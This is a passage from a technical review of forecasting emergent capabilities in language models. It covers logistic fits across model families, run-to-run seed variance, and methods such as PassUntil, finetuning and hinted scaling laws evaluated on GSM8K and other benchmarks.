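2. They used these three numbers, S, to predict the error on a new task with an S-shaped curve: error = h / (1 + e^(−(α + β·S))). Here α and β are constants fitted to the task, and h is the error of a model with no ability at all.
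3. To make the horizontal axis easier to read, they calculated how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match each model's capability.

They applied the method to tasks that Wei and colleagues had labeled emergent, including three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. With so many models on one axis, accuracy followed smooth S-shaped curves. They fitted the curves to weaker models and used them to forecast the accuracy of stronger ones. For the two language tasks, they fitted to the 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs and held out the other 30. For arithmetic, they lowered the limit to a quarter of that because too many models under the original limit had nearly perfect scores. They could often use models that scored only slightly above chance to forecast where accuracy would start rising sharply. Forecasts from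 compute alone were much worse.

In May 2024 they also published their formulas, before the new models came out. By September, developers had released 20 more models that they could test, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts for the four tasks held up well. On another task, transliterating from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the method predicted that performance would rise but didn't closely match how it rose.

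Ruan and colleagues remark that with five models spread over many orders of magnitude, a score can look discontinuous even if it follows "a smooth but rapidly varying sigmoid". Such a curve is still sharp, so their results are evidence against a true discontinuity but not against sharpness.

A more serious objection is that pooling the families means plotting task scores against other benchmark scores instead of against scale. If MMLU scores jump at a certain model size, a task that jumps with them will still give a smooth curve when plotted against MMLU. Ruan and colleagues partly answer this by finding that, within a family, their main capability measure rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, which explains over 90% of its variation. But Llama 2, the family they used to convert capability into compute, has only three sizes, and three rising points often lie close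 to a line. The evidence that these abilities improve together is therefore stronger than the evidence that each rises smoothly with scale.

The new axis also changes what counts as a forecast. Ruan and colleagues needed Llama 3.1's scores on the standard benchmarks to place it on the axis, so they were predicting one of its abilities from others it already had. A developer forecasting before training would first have to predict the capability measure itself, and any error in that prediction would carry over to the prediction for the task.

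Their data also show how scores change with scale. Meta's first Llama family has four models whose compute spans a factor of 14, about the same as the gap between the two largest GPT-3 models. They scored 36, 48, 58 and 64% on MMLU. Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family has seven models, which scored from 39% to 77%, with no more than 10 points between one model and the next. Neither family starts at the chance level of 25%, so the scores don't show how abruptly MMLU performance first rises above it, and both families used newer training data than GPT-3. But the scores do show that much of the rise can be gradual when a developer trains models at intermediate scales.

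### How many models must lie on the rise

The spacing of model sizes also limits forecasts made within one family. A logistic curve from 0 to 100% has two unknowns, its midpoint and its width, so two exact scores would determine it. But real scores contain sampling error, and on the flat early part of the curve a small error has a large effect on the fit.

On the curve from the opening example, suppose each model is 1.78 times the scale of the one before and the test has 500 questions. A forecaster whose two largest models score 1.2% and 3.6% is relying on about 6 and 18 correct answers. Allowing for one standard error either way in the estimated slope, the forecaster would place the midpoint anywhere from 3 to 21 times the scale of the larger model. The correct figure is 5.6. If the two largest models instead score 10% and 25%, the range narrows to between 1.6 and 2.0 times the scale of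 the larger model, and the correct figure is 1.78.

The early rise is even harder to detect on multiple-choice tests. With four options, a model that has completed 3.6% of the rise scores 27.7%, compared with 25% for guessing, and the standard error on 500 questions is about two points. The model at the 10% mark, which scores 32.5%, would be the first clearly above guessing.

A reasonable target for this kind of forecast is therefore two models between the 10% and 50% marks. To guarantee this wherever the curve falls, the spacing between models, in factors of ten, must be at most a quarter of the transition width. Each model can then be at most 1.78 times as large as the one before it for a width of one, or 1.33 times for a width of one half. In both the GPT-3 and Gopher families, the gap between the two largest models is so wide that a curve with a width of one could rise from 10% to 90%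 entirely within it.

The compute needed to fill such gaps helps to explain why they are common. If each model uses ten times as much compute as the next smaller one, all the smaller models together use about 11% as much as the largest. If each uses 1.78 times as much, the smaller models together use about 1.3 times as much as the largest.

Ruan and colleagues ran into the same limits when they tried to forecast from compute within single families. They typically needed at least five models, and even then success depended on the task. Forecasts from the Qwen1.5 models were accurate for one language task but not the other, and those from OPT, a Meta family, were accurate for only one of the two arithmetic tasks. The forecast ranges tended to widen when few models scored above chance, as on the Persian questions.

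The choice of models can matter as much as their number when making a forecast. In another test, Ruan and colleagues predicted how well models would solve math problems with and without writing out their reasoning. Forecasts based on 12 models, selected to represent the range of capabilities, were almost as accurate as forecasts based on all 47. Forecasts based on random sets were much less accurate, even with 16 models. However, no selection helps if the curve has a sharp break far beyond the largest model, a limit that Caballero and colleagues found for four-digit addition.

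### Hundreds of runs at the same size

The discussion so far has assumed one score per model size. Retraining a model with a different random seed changes its starting parameters and usually the order of its training data, which may change its score. Few developers can afford to repeat large runs, so most published curves have one run per size.

Zhao and colleagues studied this variation in small transformers trained from scratch on two tasks, addition and counting from one number to another. For addition, the models wrote the digits in reverse order with hints about their positions. They trained on lengths up to 35 and were tested at length 40. For counting, they trained on lengths up to 30 and were tested at length 60. At each size, the researchers used 200 seeds for addition and 250 for counting.

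At many model sizes, some training runs learned a method that worked on longer problems, others mostly failed, and few scored in between. A developer who trains one model per size may get a failure at one size and a success at the next, which looks like a sudden jump. Another developer may get successes at every size and see gradual improvement.

As model size increased, performance on the counting task stayed low and then jumped for seed 93, but improved almost in a straight line for seed 205. These were the most extreme cases among 250 seeds, so they show possible outcomes rather than typical ones. Using the same seed for a small and a large model also doesn't give them related starting points, so each curve is a series of separate random draws.

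An invented example shows how a gradual change in the odds can look abrupt. Suppose a failed run scores 0% and a successful one 90%, and the chance of success rises by 20 points from one size to the next:

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Average score | 18% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Most common score | 0% | 0% | 90% | 90% |

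The average rises by 18 points at each step, but the most common score jumps from 0 to 90%. If a developer trains one model at each size, there is a 54% chance of seeing a single clean jump, which could come at any of the three steps, and an 8% chance of seeing no change. In the remaining cases, the score falls at least once as the models grow, and the developer might conclude that the trend on the task reverses.

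In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments, the most common accuracy rose sharply at a certain model size, while the average accuracy and the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly changed gradually. On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose again as the models became wider. The average among successful runs kept improving, so the fall came from a lower chance of success. Some of the U-shaped curves in larger language models might have the same cause, but repeated training runs would be needed to establish that.

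The average does not always change gradually. In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn English statements into questions, with 80 seeds for each setting. The training questions fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one, and other training sentences contained hints about which to use. When the share of sentences favoring the correct rule reached 10%, average test accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80%. Larger models did better on the whole, but the result of any single run was harder to predict. Models with three layers clustered around 70%, while those with six mostly scored 100% but sometimes 0%.

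### The smallest size that can succeed

One change in the addition experiment was abrupt even across hundreds of runs. The smallest models all failed, but a separate cluster of highly successful runs appeared once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer (the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on). Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity needed to learn the task. Most runs succeeded only in larger models.

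A developer with one run per size could easily miss this threshold. If 10% of runs succeed at the smallest capable size, nine out of ten developers will see a failure there and think the ability needs a larger model. The counting task gives some support for a hard limit. Single-layer models always failed on long sequences, however wide they were, although they were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on.

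The spacing between model sizes limits this result too. Going from one attention head to two doubled the model's width and so roughly quadrupled its parameters. The experiment can't show whether the successful cluster would have appeared gradually at widths in between. There is no intermediate depth to test between two layers and three.

### Clusters in MMLU scores

Retraining a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took Qwen2.5, a family of already trained models, replaced the parameters of the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, and continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU practice questions. For the 500-million-parameter model, they did this 80 times for each mixture.

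When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to 0%, far below chance, because they didn't give a valid answer. At 10%, one cluster stayed near 0% and another reached 25% or more. Above 20%, all the copies scored around chance or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level with only 10%.

These clusters mainly separate copies that learned to answer in the multiple-choice format from copies that did not, so they provide little evidence about whether knowledge appears abruptly. The copies also shared most of their original training, so independent runs might vary differently. The larger model went through its training data five times and the smaller one only twice, so size may not be the only reason the larger model did better.

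The clusters also appear in the loss on MMLU answers, so threshold scoring alone doesn't explain them. If there were really only one cluster, a statistical test found, the chance of such a pattern would be less than 0.1%. The loss also separated groups among the weak copies that accuracy had lumped together. For addition, Zhao and colleagues took the loss on the worst token in each answer and averaged it over the test, and most of the clustering remained. They used the worst token because errors were rare, and averaging over all tokens would have hidden them. But ordinary training loss formed a single smooth cluster across the 80 copies, so the split was specific to the task.

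### Repeated runs of real language models

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the same effect in complete training runs on ordinary text. They used Pythia, a family of public models with many copies saved during training, and tested five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each.

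One task gave the model a sequence, repeated it without the last item, and asked for that item. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, depending on the seed. All ten models trained at 160 million parameters learned it, as did all ten at 410 million. Success may still not be certain at either size, because a true success rate of 74% would produce ten successes out of ten about one time in twenty.

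Some runs also learned the task much earlier in training than others of the same size, although larger models learned faster on average. The model's probability for the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and the next, typically 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Because this probability is a continuous score, a scoring threshold can't explain the jump.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the change to the model's attention heads, which had learned where in the earlier text to find the answer. They inserted the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into a copy of the model from just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that learning these patterns was the bottleneck.

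However, each result comes from a single prompt. When the researchers used several prompts for the same task, the jumps came at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually than the result for any one prompt. The models were also small and the tasks simple, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether larger models acquire more advanced skills in the same way.

### What is left to chance

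When the outcomes form two clusters, part of the unpredictability is due to chance, because nobody can tell before training which cluster a run will fall into. In the invented example, 60% of the models at the third size score 90% and the rest score 0%. A forecast of 54%, the correct average, misses every model by at least 36 points. A forecast of 90% is right 60% of the time, and with a tolerance of 10 points no single number can do better. More closely spaced sizes or a better formula for the curve would not change this, so the sensible forecast is a probability for each outcome.

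This also limits what a forecaster can learn from averages. In their addition experiment, Caballero and colleagues averaged over many seeds at each amount of data, which gives a precise curve for the average. But if the runs formed clusters, a forecaster who predicted that curve perfectly still would not know how the next run would turn out.

The share of runs that succeed, the typical score of a successful run and the smallest size at which success is possible are regular features of a model family. Zhao and colleagues argue that forecasters should predict both the chance of success and the score of a successful run. Estimating the chance of success takes many runs. If the true rate is 50%, an estimate from ten runs will typically be off by 16 percentage points, and one from 200 runs by 3.5.

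Chance matters less for a broad benchmark whose parts depend on separate skills. If each of MMLU's 57 subjects relied on a skill that a run acquires with a 50% chance, independently of the others, the total score would typically vary between runs by about 7% of the full rise. But if every subject depends on the same skill, such as answering with a letter, the whole rise depends on whether the run acquires that skill.

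Chance matters only over a certain range of model sizes. Models below the minimum capacity always fail, and in several of these experiments nearly all the large models succeeded. An ability that varied from run to run in a small model may therefore be reliable in a much larger one. For harder abilities, that range might fall at the size of the most advanced models, but checking this with hundreds of training runs would be far too expensive.

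## How the forecasting method affects the verdict

Two forecasters can study the same models, try to predict the same score and allow the same error, but disagree about whether the score was predictable because they use different methods. GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems, allows a close comparison because researchers have tried several forecasting methods on it. Its answers are numbers, so weak models score near zero.

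Most of these attempts used Delphi, an open model family from the Marin team. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested Delphi models at 12 levels of training compute, from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs, with three seeds at every level except the highest, which had one. That largest model, with 25 billion parameters, solved 25.9% of the problems. Every model below 10²² FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2%. The task is to forecast the 25.9% from the weaker models' results.

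### Fitting a curve to the scores

The simplest method fits a logistic curve to the weaker models' scores:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁C + a₀)))

Here C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, a₁ sets how steep the curve is, and a₀ sets where it rises. The forecaster estimates both constants from the weaker models and reads off the curve's value at C = 23.

This forecast was 13 points too low with models of up to 10²⁰ FLOPs. Adding models of up to 10²² FLOPs reduced the error only to 12 points. With just the three smallest levels, the forecast was too high.

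Forecasts from near-zero scores are unreliable because tiny differences between the scores can change the fitted curve a lot. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs scores 1%. If a model with a tenth of the compute scores 0.5%, the logistic curve through both points reaches 8% at 10²³ FLOPs. If the smaller model scores 0.1% instead, the curve reaches 91%. Van Adrichem and colleagues saw an error of this size on AIME, a high school math competition. The curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted a score close to 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%.

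### Forecasting the loss first

Loss keeps improving while scores stay flat, so a forecaster can predict the loss first and then convert it into a score. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team registered a forecast of the largest model's final loss in advance, using 300 times less compute than the training run, and came within 0.2%. To convert loss into a GSM8K score, the team used the approach of Ruan and colleagues, who had predicted task scores from a measure of capability instead of compute.

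Van Adrichem and colleagues reconstructed this two-step forecast. They measured each model's loss on the benchmark's worked solutions and fitted a power law with a floor to predict that loss from compute. Then they fitted a logistic curve to predict the score from the loss. When they used only weaker Delphi models for both steps, the forecast was almost zero, 16 to 24 points too low, because they still had to fit the logistic curve to models that hardly ever solved a problem.

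Marin had avoided this by adding 11 models from outside the family when fitting the second curve, some of them better at GSM8K than the largest Delphi model. With these, the curve from loss to score fitted well, but the reconstructed forecasts were still poor. The largest Delphi model was close to the steepest part of the curve, where a small error in the predicted loss becomes a large error in the score. A developer training the most capable model so far would also have no stronger models to include in the fit.

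### Sampling until the model succeeds

Two models can both score zero on a test even if one of them is a hundred times as likely to succeed. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured such differences with a method called PassUntil. The model attempts a problem over and over until it has succeeded r times, and the tester divides r by the number of attempts, K:

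estimated success rate = r / K

Hu and colleagues stopped sampling after as few as one or two successes (r = 1 or 2), or after about 100,000 attempts, so they could detect success rates of around 1 in 100,000. Stopping after so few successes tends to make the estimated rate too high. If the true rate is 1%, the estimate averages 4.7% with r = 1 and 1.9% with r = 2. This bias matters less for their forecasts than for the rates themselves, because they measured small and large models the same way.

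To make a forecast, they used the same kind of formula that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had derived for exact match. It gives the success rate P of a model with N parameters as

P(N) = exp(−c × N^(−α))

where c and α are constants. Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line:

log(−log P) = log c − α × log N

The forecaster measures success rates in small models, transforms them, fits a line to the transformed values, extends it to the larger model and converts the result back into a success rate.

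Hu and colleagues trained two families of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and used the models with up to 1.5 billion to forecast how the largest would perform. Training data grew in proportion to model size, so the horizon, the ratio of the largest model's training compute to that of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, was about 2.6. They tested the forecasts on HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems, and two BIG-Bench tasks.

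A single line for a whole benchmark is only approximate, because a model may almost always solve the easy problems while almost never solving the hard ones. Hu and colleagues therefore also made a separate forecast for each problem and averaged the forecasts. For problems that small models hardly ever solved, they forecast the loss on the correct answer and converted it into a success rate, using a relationship they had fitted on easier problems.

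| Task | Actual success rate | Forecast with one line | Forecast problem by problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first family | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, second family | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding, second family | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, second family | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The abstract reports the best of these results, the 5.987% prediction, which has a relative error of 0.05%. On Emoji Movie, the same method had a relative error of 19%, and the single line did better. All the errors are below one percentage point, but always predicting zero would never have missed by more than six points. These tests are good evidence that the formula holds along the low early part of a curve, but they don't show that it can forecast the steep part.

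Hu and colleagues did not try PassUntil on GSM8K, but van Adrichem and colleagues tried a related method. It uses pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. They fitted scores at several values of k together and used the fit to forecast the ordinary score. This generally did better than fitting a curve to the ordinary scores alone, but worse than their own method. *Pretraining Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that the choice of k affects how accurately pass@k forecasts extend to models trained with more compute.

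PassUntil doesn't suit multiple-choice tests. If guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, random variation in the results hides a skill that adds 1 in 100,000 to the success rate.

### Accelerated emergence

Hu and colleagues also used their straight line to redefine emergence. If log(−log P) falls in a straight line as log N increases, the task follows the scaling law. If the decline gets steeper as models grow, performance improves faster than the law predicts, which they call "accelerated emergence". They tested eight BIG-Bench tasks in which a model must infer an unusual pattern from examples. Five showed accelerated emergence. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded within 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to tell whether the decline got steeper.

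Accelerated emergence is closer to unpredictability than to sharpness, because anyone who extends the line from small models will forecast too low a score for larger ones. An accelerating curve can still be gradual, and a task that follows the law exactly can have a very sharp curve if α is large. GPT-3's three-digit addition seems to be an example of accelerated emergence, since α was much higher among the larger models.

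Hu and colleagues used this definition to test a popular explanation of emergence, that it comes from tasks with many steps. They proved that if success on each step follows the scaling law, success on the whole task slows down relative to the law instead of accelerating. The model improves quickly at first because of progress on the easy steps, but later the hardest step limits its improvement.

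Hu and colleagues proposed instead that a model may contain several circuits, or internal mechanisms, that can each solve the task. If the best circuit determines success, a fast-improving one can overtake the others as models grow, and the curve accelerates. A formula with two circuits fitted the results better than a straight line, but it also had more constants to adjust. They describe their check of this explanation as superficial, and for these tasks they only fitted curves and made no forecasts.

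### Finetuning weak models

A weak model that can't do a task after seeing a few examples may learn it if it is finetuned, or trained further, on several hundred. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* to forecast when stronger models would manage with only a few examples. Finetuned models' scores also stayed flat and then rose as models got stronger, but the rise began in weaker models than it did without finetuning. Finetuning on more examples made it begin even earlier.

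Like Du and colleagues, they measured scale by training loss, L, and assumed that scores start to rise once it falls below an onset point, E. B is the base level and A is the slope of the rise:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

The onset point depends on the number of finetuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + E₀

where k, α and E₀ are constants. The forecast takes four steps:

1. Collect copies of a weak model saved at different points in its training.
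2. Finetune the copies on different amounts of data and test each one.
3. Fit both formulas together to find how the onset moves as D changes.
4. Set D to the number of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt and calculate E.

Snell and colleagues used copies of an OpenLLaMA model with 3 billion parameters to forecast the onset they had seen in models with 7 and 13 billion. They tested the method on GSM8K, MMLU, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, and all four forecasts met their criterion for success, which was to come within 0.1 of the true onset in loss. They then removed the strongest copies to test forecasts further ahead. The method still worked at up to 4.3 times the compute on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only 2.3 times on CoLA and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA.

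The GSM8K figure is less certain than it looks. One forecast narrowly failed, although forecasts using more evidence and forecasts using less both succeeded, which suggests that luck played a part. The tolerance was also fairly generous, since lowering the loss from 1.9 to 1.8 takes a model about twice as large, according to the formula that Kaplan and colleagues found for text in general.

This method forecasts where a rise begins, so a forecaster can't use it to predict what the largest Delphi model will score. Its horizon is also short. Snell and colleagues contrast it with the thousandfold horizon OpenAI reported for GPT-4, on tasks where smaller models were already making progress.

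Snell and colleagues made one forecast without knowing the answer. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. They used finetuned copies of the three Llama 2 models to estimate that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. They had no Llama 2 model of that size to check the estimate against.

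### Showing the model part of the solution

Instead of changing the model, van Adrichem and colleagues made the problems easier by giving hints. They varied the amount of help, H, in three ways:

- In truncation, the prompt includes the first part of a worked solution, so H = 0.3 reveals the first 30%.
- In masking, the prompt shows a randomly chosen share H of the solution's words and hides the rest.
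- In logit mixing, a stronger "teacher" model helps to choose each token. The system adds H times the teacher's ratings of the possible next tokens to the model's own ratings.

With H = 0, all three leave the original benchmark unchanged. For GSM8K, the teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the full solution in its prompt.

Scores rose smoothly with H, even in models that scored near zero without help. When masking left half the words visible, every Delphi model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upward scored above 7%. More help had much the same effect as more compute, so van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a single formula to both:

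score = max(F, B + (A − B) / (1 + e^(−z))), with z = β₁C + β₂H + β₃

F is the floor at which very weak models score, B and A are the lower and upper limits of the S-shaped curve, and C is again the logarithm of compute. The constants β₁ and β₂ give the effects of compute and hints, and β₃ shifts the curve.

Suppose raising H by 0.5 helps as much as ten times the compute. A weak model's score with half the solution then indicates what a model with ten times the compute would score with no help. The forecaster can estimate the effect of compute from hinted scores well above zero, then set H = 0 to forecast the original benchmark.

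Logit mixing used Delphi models of at most 10²⁰ FLOPs to forecast the largest model's score of 25.9% to within 3 points, at a horizon of 1,000. The ordinary curve, using the same models, missed by 13 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, the score is therefore predictable by logit mixing and unpredictable by the ordinary curve. The study's other benchmarks were AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects. Across all the model families and benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 points without.

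The success of the logit-mixing forecast depended on repeated training runs. When Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the forecast with nine different sets of weaker Delphi models, the average error was 3.3 points. With only the original seed at each level of compute, it was 10.2 points. A forecaster with one training run per level could therefore have used the right method and still made a large error.

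The type of hint matters as well. At horizons beyond ten, forecasts for GSM8K were much too low with masking and much too high with truncation. Their average did well because the errors partly canceled, which may not happen in other families. Logit mixing had a different problem on AIME, where small Qwen2.5 models sometimes outscored larger ones at the same hint level. The small models had weaker preferences among tokens, so the teacher had more influence on their answers.

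Some hints give the forecaster no information. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues replaced the model's answer with the correct one in a share H of attempts. With H = 0.3, every model that would otherwise score zero scores exactly 30%, so the easier test doesn't show which of them is closer to success. They proved that the same is true of any hint whose effect depends only on a model's original score. A hint is therefore useful only if it can produce different scores for models that score the same on the original benchmark.

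The forecasts also benefited somewhat from hindsight, because Van Adrichem and colleagues chose their formula after seeing that S-shaped curves fitted the scores of the whole Delphi family, including its largest model.

### How often simple trends hold

A good forecast for GSM8K doesn't mean that most task scores are predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often a simple formula connects a model's loss to its score:

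score = a × e^(c·x) + b

where x measures how well the model predicts held-out text, and a, b and c are constants. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly in this way. On the others, scores fell with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, were very noisy or followed an S-shaped curve.

The 39% is the share of tasks that one kind of formula fits, so the other 61% aren't necessarily unpredictable. A logistic curve might forecast some of the S-shaped ones well. Also, a formula that fits all the points afterward might not have predicted the later points from the earlier ones.

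The same task can also look predictable in one study and not in another. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tasks. Performance on CommonsenseQA followed a clean trend in one study but changed direction in the other, which used fewer answer options. Performance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the study whose models covered a narrow range of losses, but a clearer trend in the study with a wider range. Lourie and colleagues conclude that scaling laws are to some extent "investigator-specific", and that forecasters should check them in their own setting before relying on them.

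### Probability on the wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests have an additional problem, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces through the steps of scoring. The tester starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct option, out of everything it could write. Converting this to an ordinary probability changes little. The tester then divides by the total probability of all the listed options and gives a point if the correct option has the largest share.

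They measured how strongly each of these quantities correlated with compute on each question, using five model families and 12 benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science exam questions, the logarithm of the probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of questions. After the division, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and the share was lower still for accuracy. Using the Brier score, which is continuous, did not restore the relationship.

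The division weakens the relationship because it brings in the probabilities of the incorrect options. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 40%. If the other three have 20% each, the model scores a point, but if one of them has 60%, it scores nothing. A forecaster who predicted the 40% exactly would still not know the score. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because each result depends on how the probability is spread across that question's options.

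Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. That might work, since these probabilities tend to rise with compute too. But for any given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude.

This explanation doesn't apply to GSM8K, where the model writes its own answer, but it does mean that success on GSM8K may not carry over to multiple-choice tests such as MMLU. Van Adrichem and colleagues also avoided multiple-choice questions when selecting their subset of Humanity's Last Exam.

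### Forecasters that learn from other training runs

If no single formula suits every task, a forecaster can train a neural network on past scaling curves to learn their shapes. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained such a network, NeuNeu, on public records of 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Each run covered 66 tasks, which gave 9,504 accuracy curves.

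For a new run, NeuNeu predicts the model's accuracy on a task during the last 80% of training. It uses the accuracy during the first 20% and the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of a sample text. Most other methods average these probabilities into a single loss, which hides whether the model is improving on common words or rare ones.

NeuNeu had an average error of 1.99 points on runs it had not learned from, compared with 3.56 points for logistic curves, even though Hu, Pan and colleagues gave the logistic curves the true future losses. NeuNeu also did better than broken neural scaling laws. Its 80% prediction ranges contained 77.6% of the results, so its stated uncertainty was about right.

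The error is low partly because many of the scores varied little. On MMLU, always predicting the average accuracy from NeuNeu's training data would have been off by 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for NeuNeu. The test is also easier than the Delphi test in one respect, because the forecaster is given part of the run it is predicting. The horizon is at most five.

### Effort and changing methods

How thoroughly a forecaster tunes the small models can matter as much as the formula. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted a scaling law for loss to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models of up to 268 million. They varied how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size before keeping the best. With 4 combinations, no law was visible. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate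 only with 256. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings, so a forecaster who chooses the settings carelessly could conclude that even loss is unpredictable.

Changes in how developers train models can also make a forecast obsolete. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of models to estimate, for each amount of compute, a score that only the top 2% of models exceed. They fitted this limit to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models above the limit stayed within two percentage points of the expected 2%. On difficult math problems, more new models exceeded it, even though they had used no more compute than earlier models.

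The human forecasters who underestimated progress on MATH had the same problem. The Delphi forecasts avoided it by using models that Marin had trained the same way.

### What the methods need

The methods differ in what they forecast as well as in how far ahead they can look:

| Method and test | Evidence it needs | Horizon in compute | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve through scores, GSM8K | Scores of weaker models | 1,000 | 13 points |
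| Loss first, then score, GSM8K | Scores of weaker models and their loss on worked solutions | 10 or more | 16 to 24 points |
| PassUntil, HumanEval and two BIG-Bench tasks | Up to 100,000 attempts per problem, and loss on correct answers | 2.6 | 0.05% to 19% of the actual success rate |
| Finetuning, GSM8K | Many copies of a weak model and training examples for the task | Up to 3.9 | Onset within 0.1 in loss |
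| Hints with logit mixing, GSM8K | Worked solutions and a stronger teacher model | 1,000 | Under 3 points |
| NeuNeu, 66 tasks | The first fifth of the training run and thousands of past curves | Up to 5 | 2.0 points on average |

Most of these tests used abilities that researchers already knew larger models had. Snell and colleagues chose four benchmarks on which OpenLLaMA's scores were known to rise. Van Adrichem and colleagues considered the forecast trivial for any family whose models all scored zero, so they left those families out of their main results. A method that always predicted a rise could therefore do quite well on such tests, and they provide little evidence of how often these methods would predict an ability that then fails to appear.

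Several methods also need material that may not exist for a new or very hard task. Finetuning requires training examples, and hints require worked solutions. PassUntil doesn't need worked solutions if the small models succeed often enough, but it still needs an easy and reliable way to check each attempt. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect suitable benchmarks to become harder to build as models improve, because each problem needs a verified solution with reasoning that people can follow.

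Long tasks make repeated sampling very expensive. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that a single attempt at one of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model, so 100,000 attempts would cost at least $300 million. Small models would be cheaper, but probably not by enough to make that many attempts practical. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest extending hints to such tests by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish the task, but they have not tried it.

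## In what sense emergence is relative to the observer

Forecasters with the same weak Delphi models could predict the largest model's GSM8K score well or badly, depending on their method. The example fits a general argument that unpredictability is relative to the forecaster:

1. To call a score unpredictable is to say that a forecast of it fails.
2. Whether a forecast fails depends on the forecaster's evidence and method as well as on the score.
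3. Forecasters differ in their evidence and methods, and both change over time.
4. So the same score can be unpredictable for one forecaster and predictable for another, or unpredictable in one year and predictable in the next.

The first premise is the questionable one, because "unpredictable" can also mean that nobody could forecast the score, whatever they knew. In that sense, a single sound forecast by anyone would show that the score had been predictable all along, but a failed forecast can't show that every other forecast would fail too.

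### Why sharpness depends less on the observer

The argument that emergence is relative to the observer is weaker for sharpness than for unpredictability. A developer who tests few models may see a jump where one who tests many sees a slope, so the steepness they report depends on which sizes they tested. But both are estimating the same transition width, and their estimates should converge as they test more models, provided they agree on the model family, scoring rule, scale axis and range of scale.

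Suppose the score never falls as models grow, and neighboring models differ in size by s orders of magnitude. The 10% and 90% marks each lie somewhere between two neighboring models, so each position is uncertain by s, and the possible widths of the interval between the marks cover a range of at most 2s. That range is two orders of magnitude if each model is ten times as large as the one before, half an order of magnitude if each is 1.78 times as large, and less than a tenth of an order of magnitude if each is 1.1 times as large. Noise in the scores adds to the uncertainty, but developers can reduce the noise with longer tests and repeated training runs.

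Unpredictability is relative to the observer's evidence in a way that sharpness is not. A developer who sees a jump because of a gap in size between the tested models may be wrong about how wide the transition is. A forecaster who can't predict the score from the same few models is still correct to call it unpredictable from that evidence.

The width still depends on choices unrelated to anyone's knowledge, such as the scale axis. Wei and colleagues point out that Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but used a similar amount of training compute. The two models are therefore 0.6 orders of magnitude apart on a parameter axis but close together on a compute axis.

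The training recipe matters as well. Snell and colleagues cite work by Blakeney and others in which adding extra data from a particular subject near the end of pretraining improved performance even on emergent tasks. Two developers with different recipes could find different widths and both be right, because their model families differ.

### Relative without being subjective

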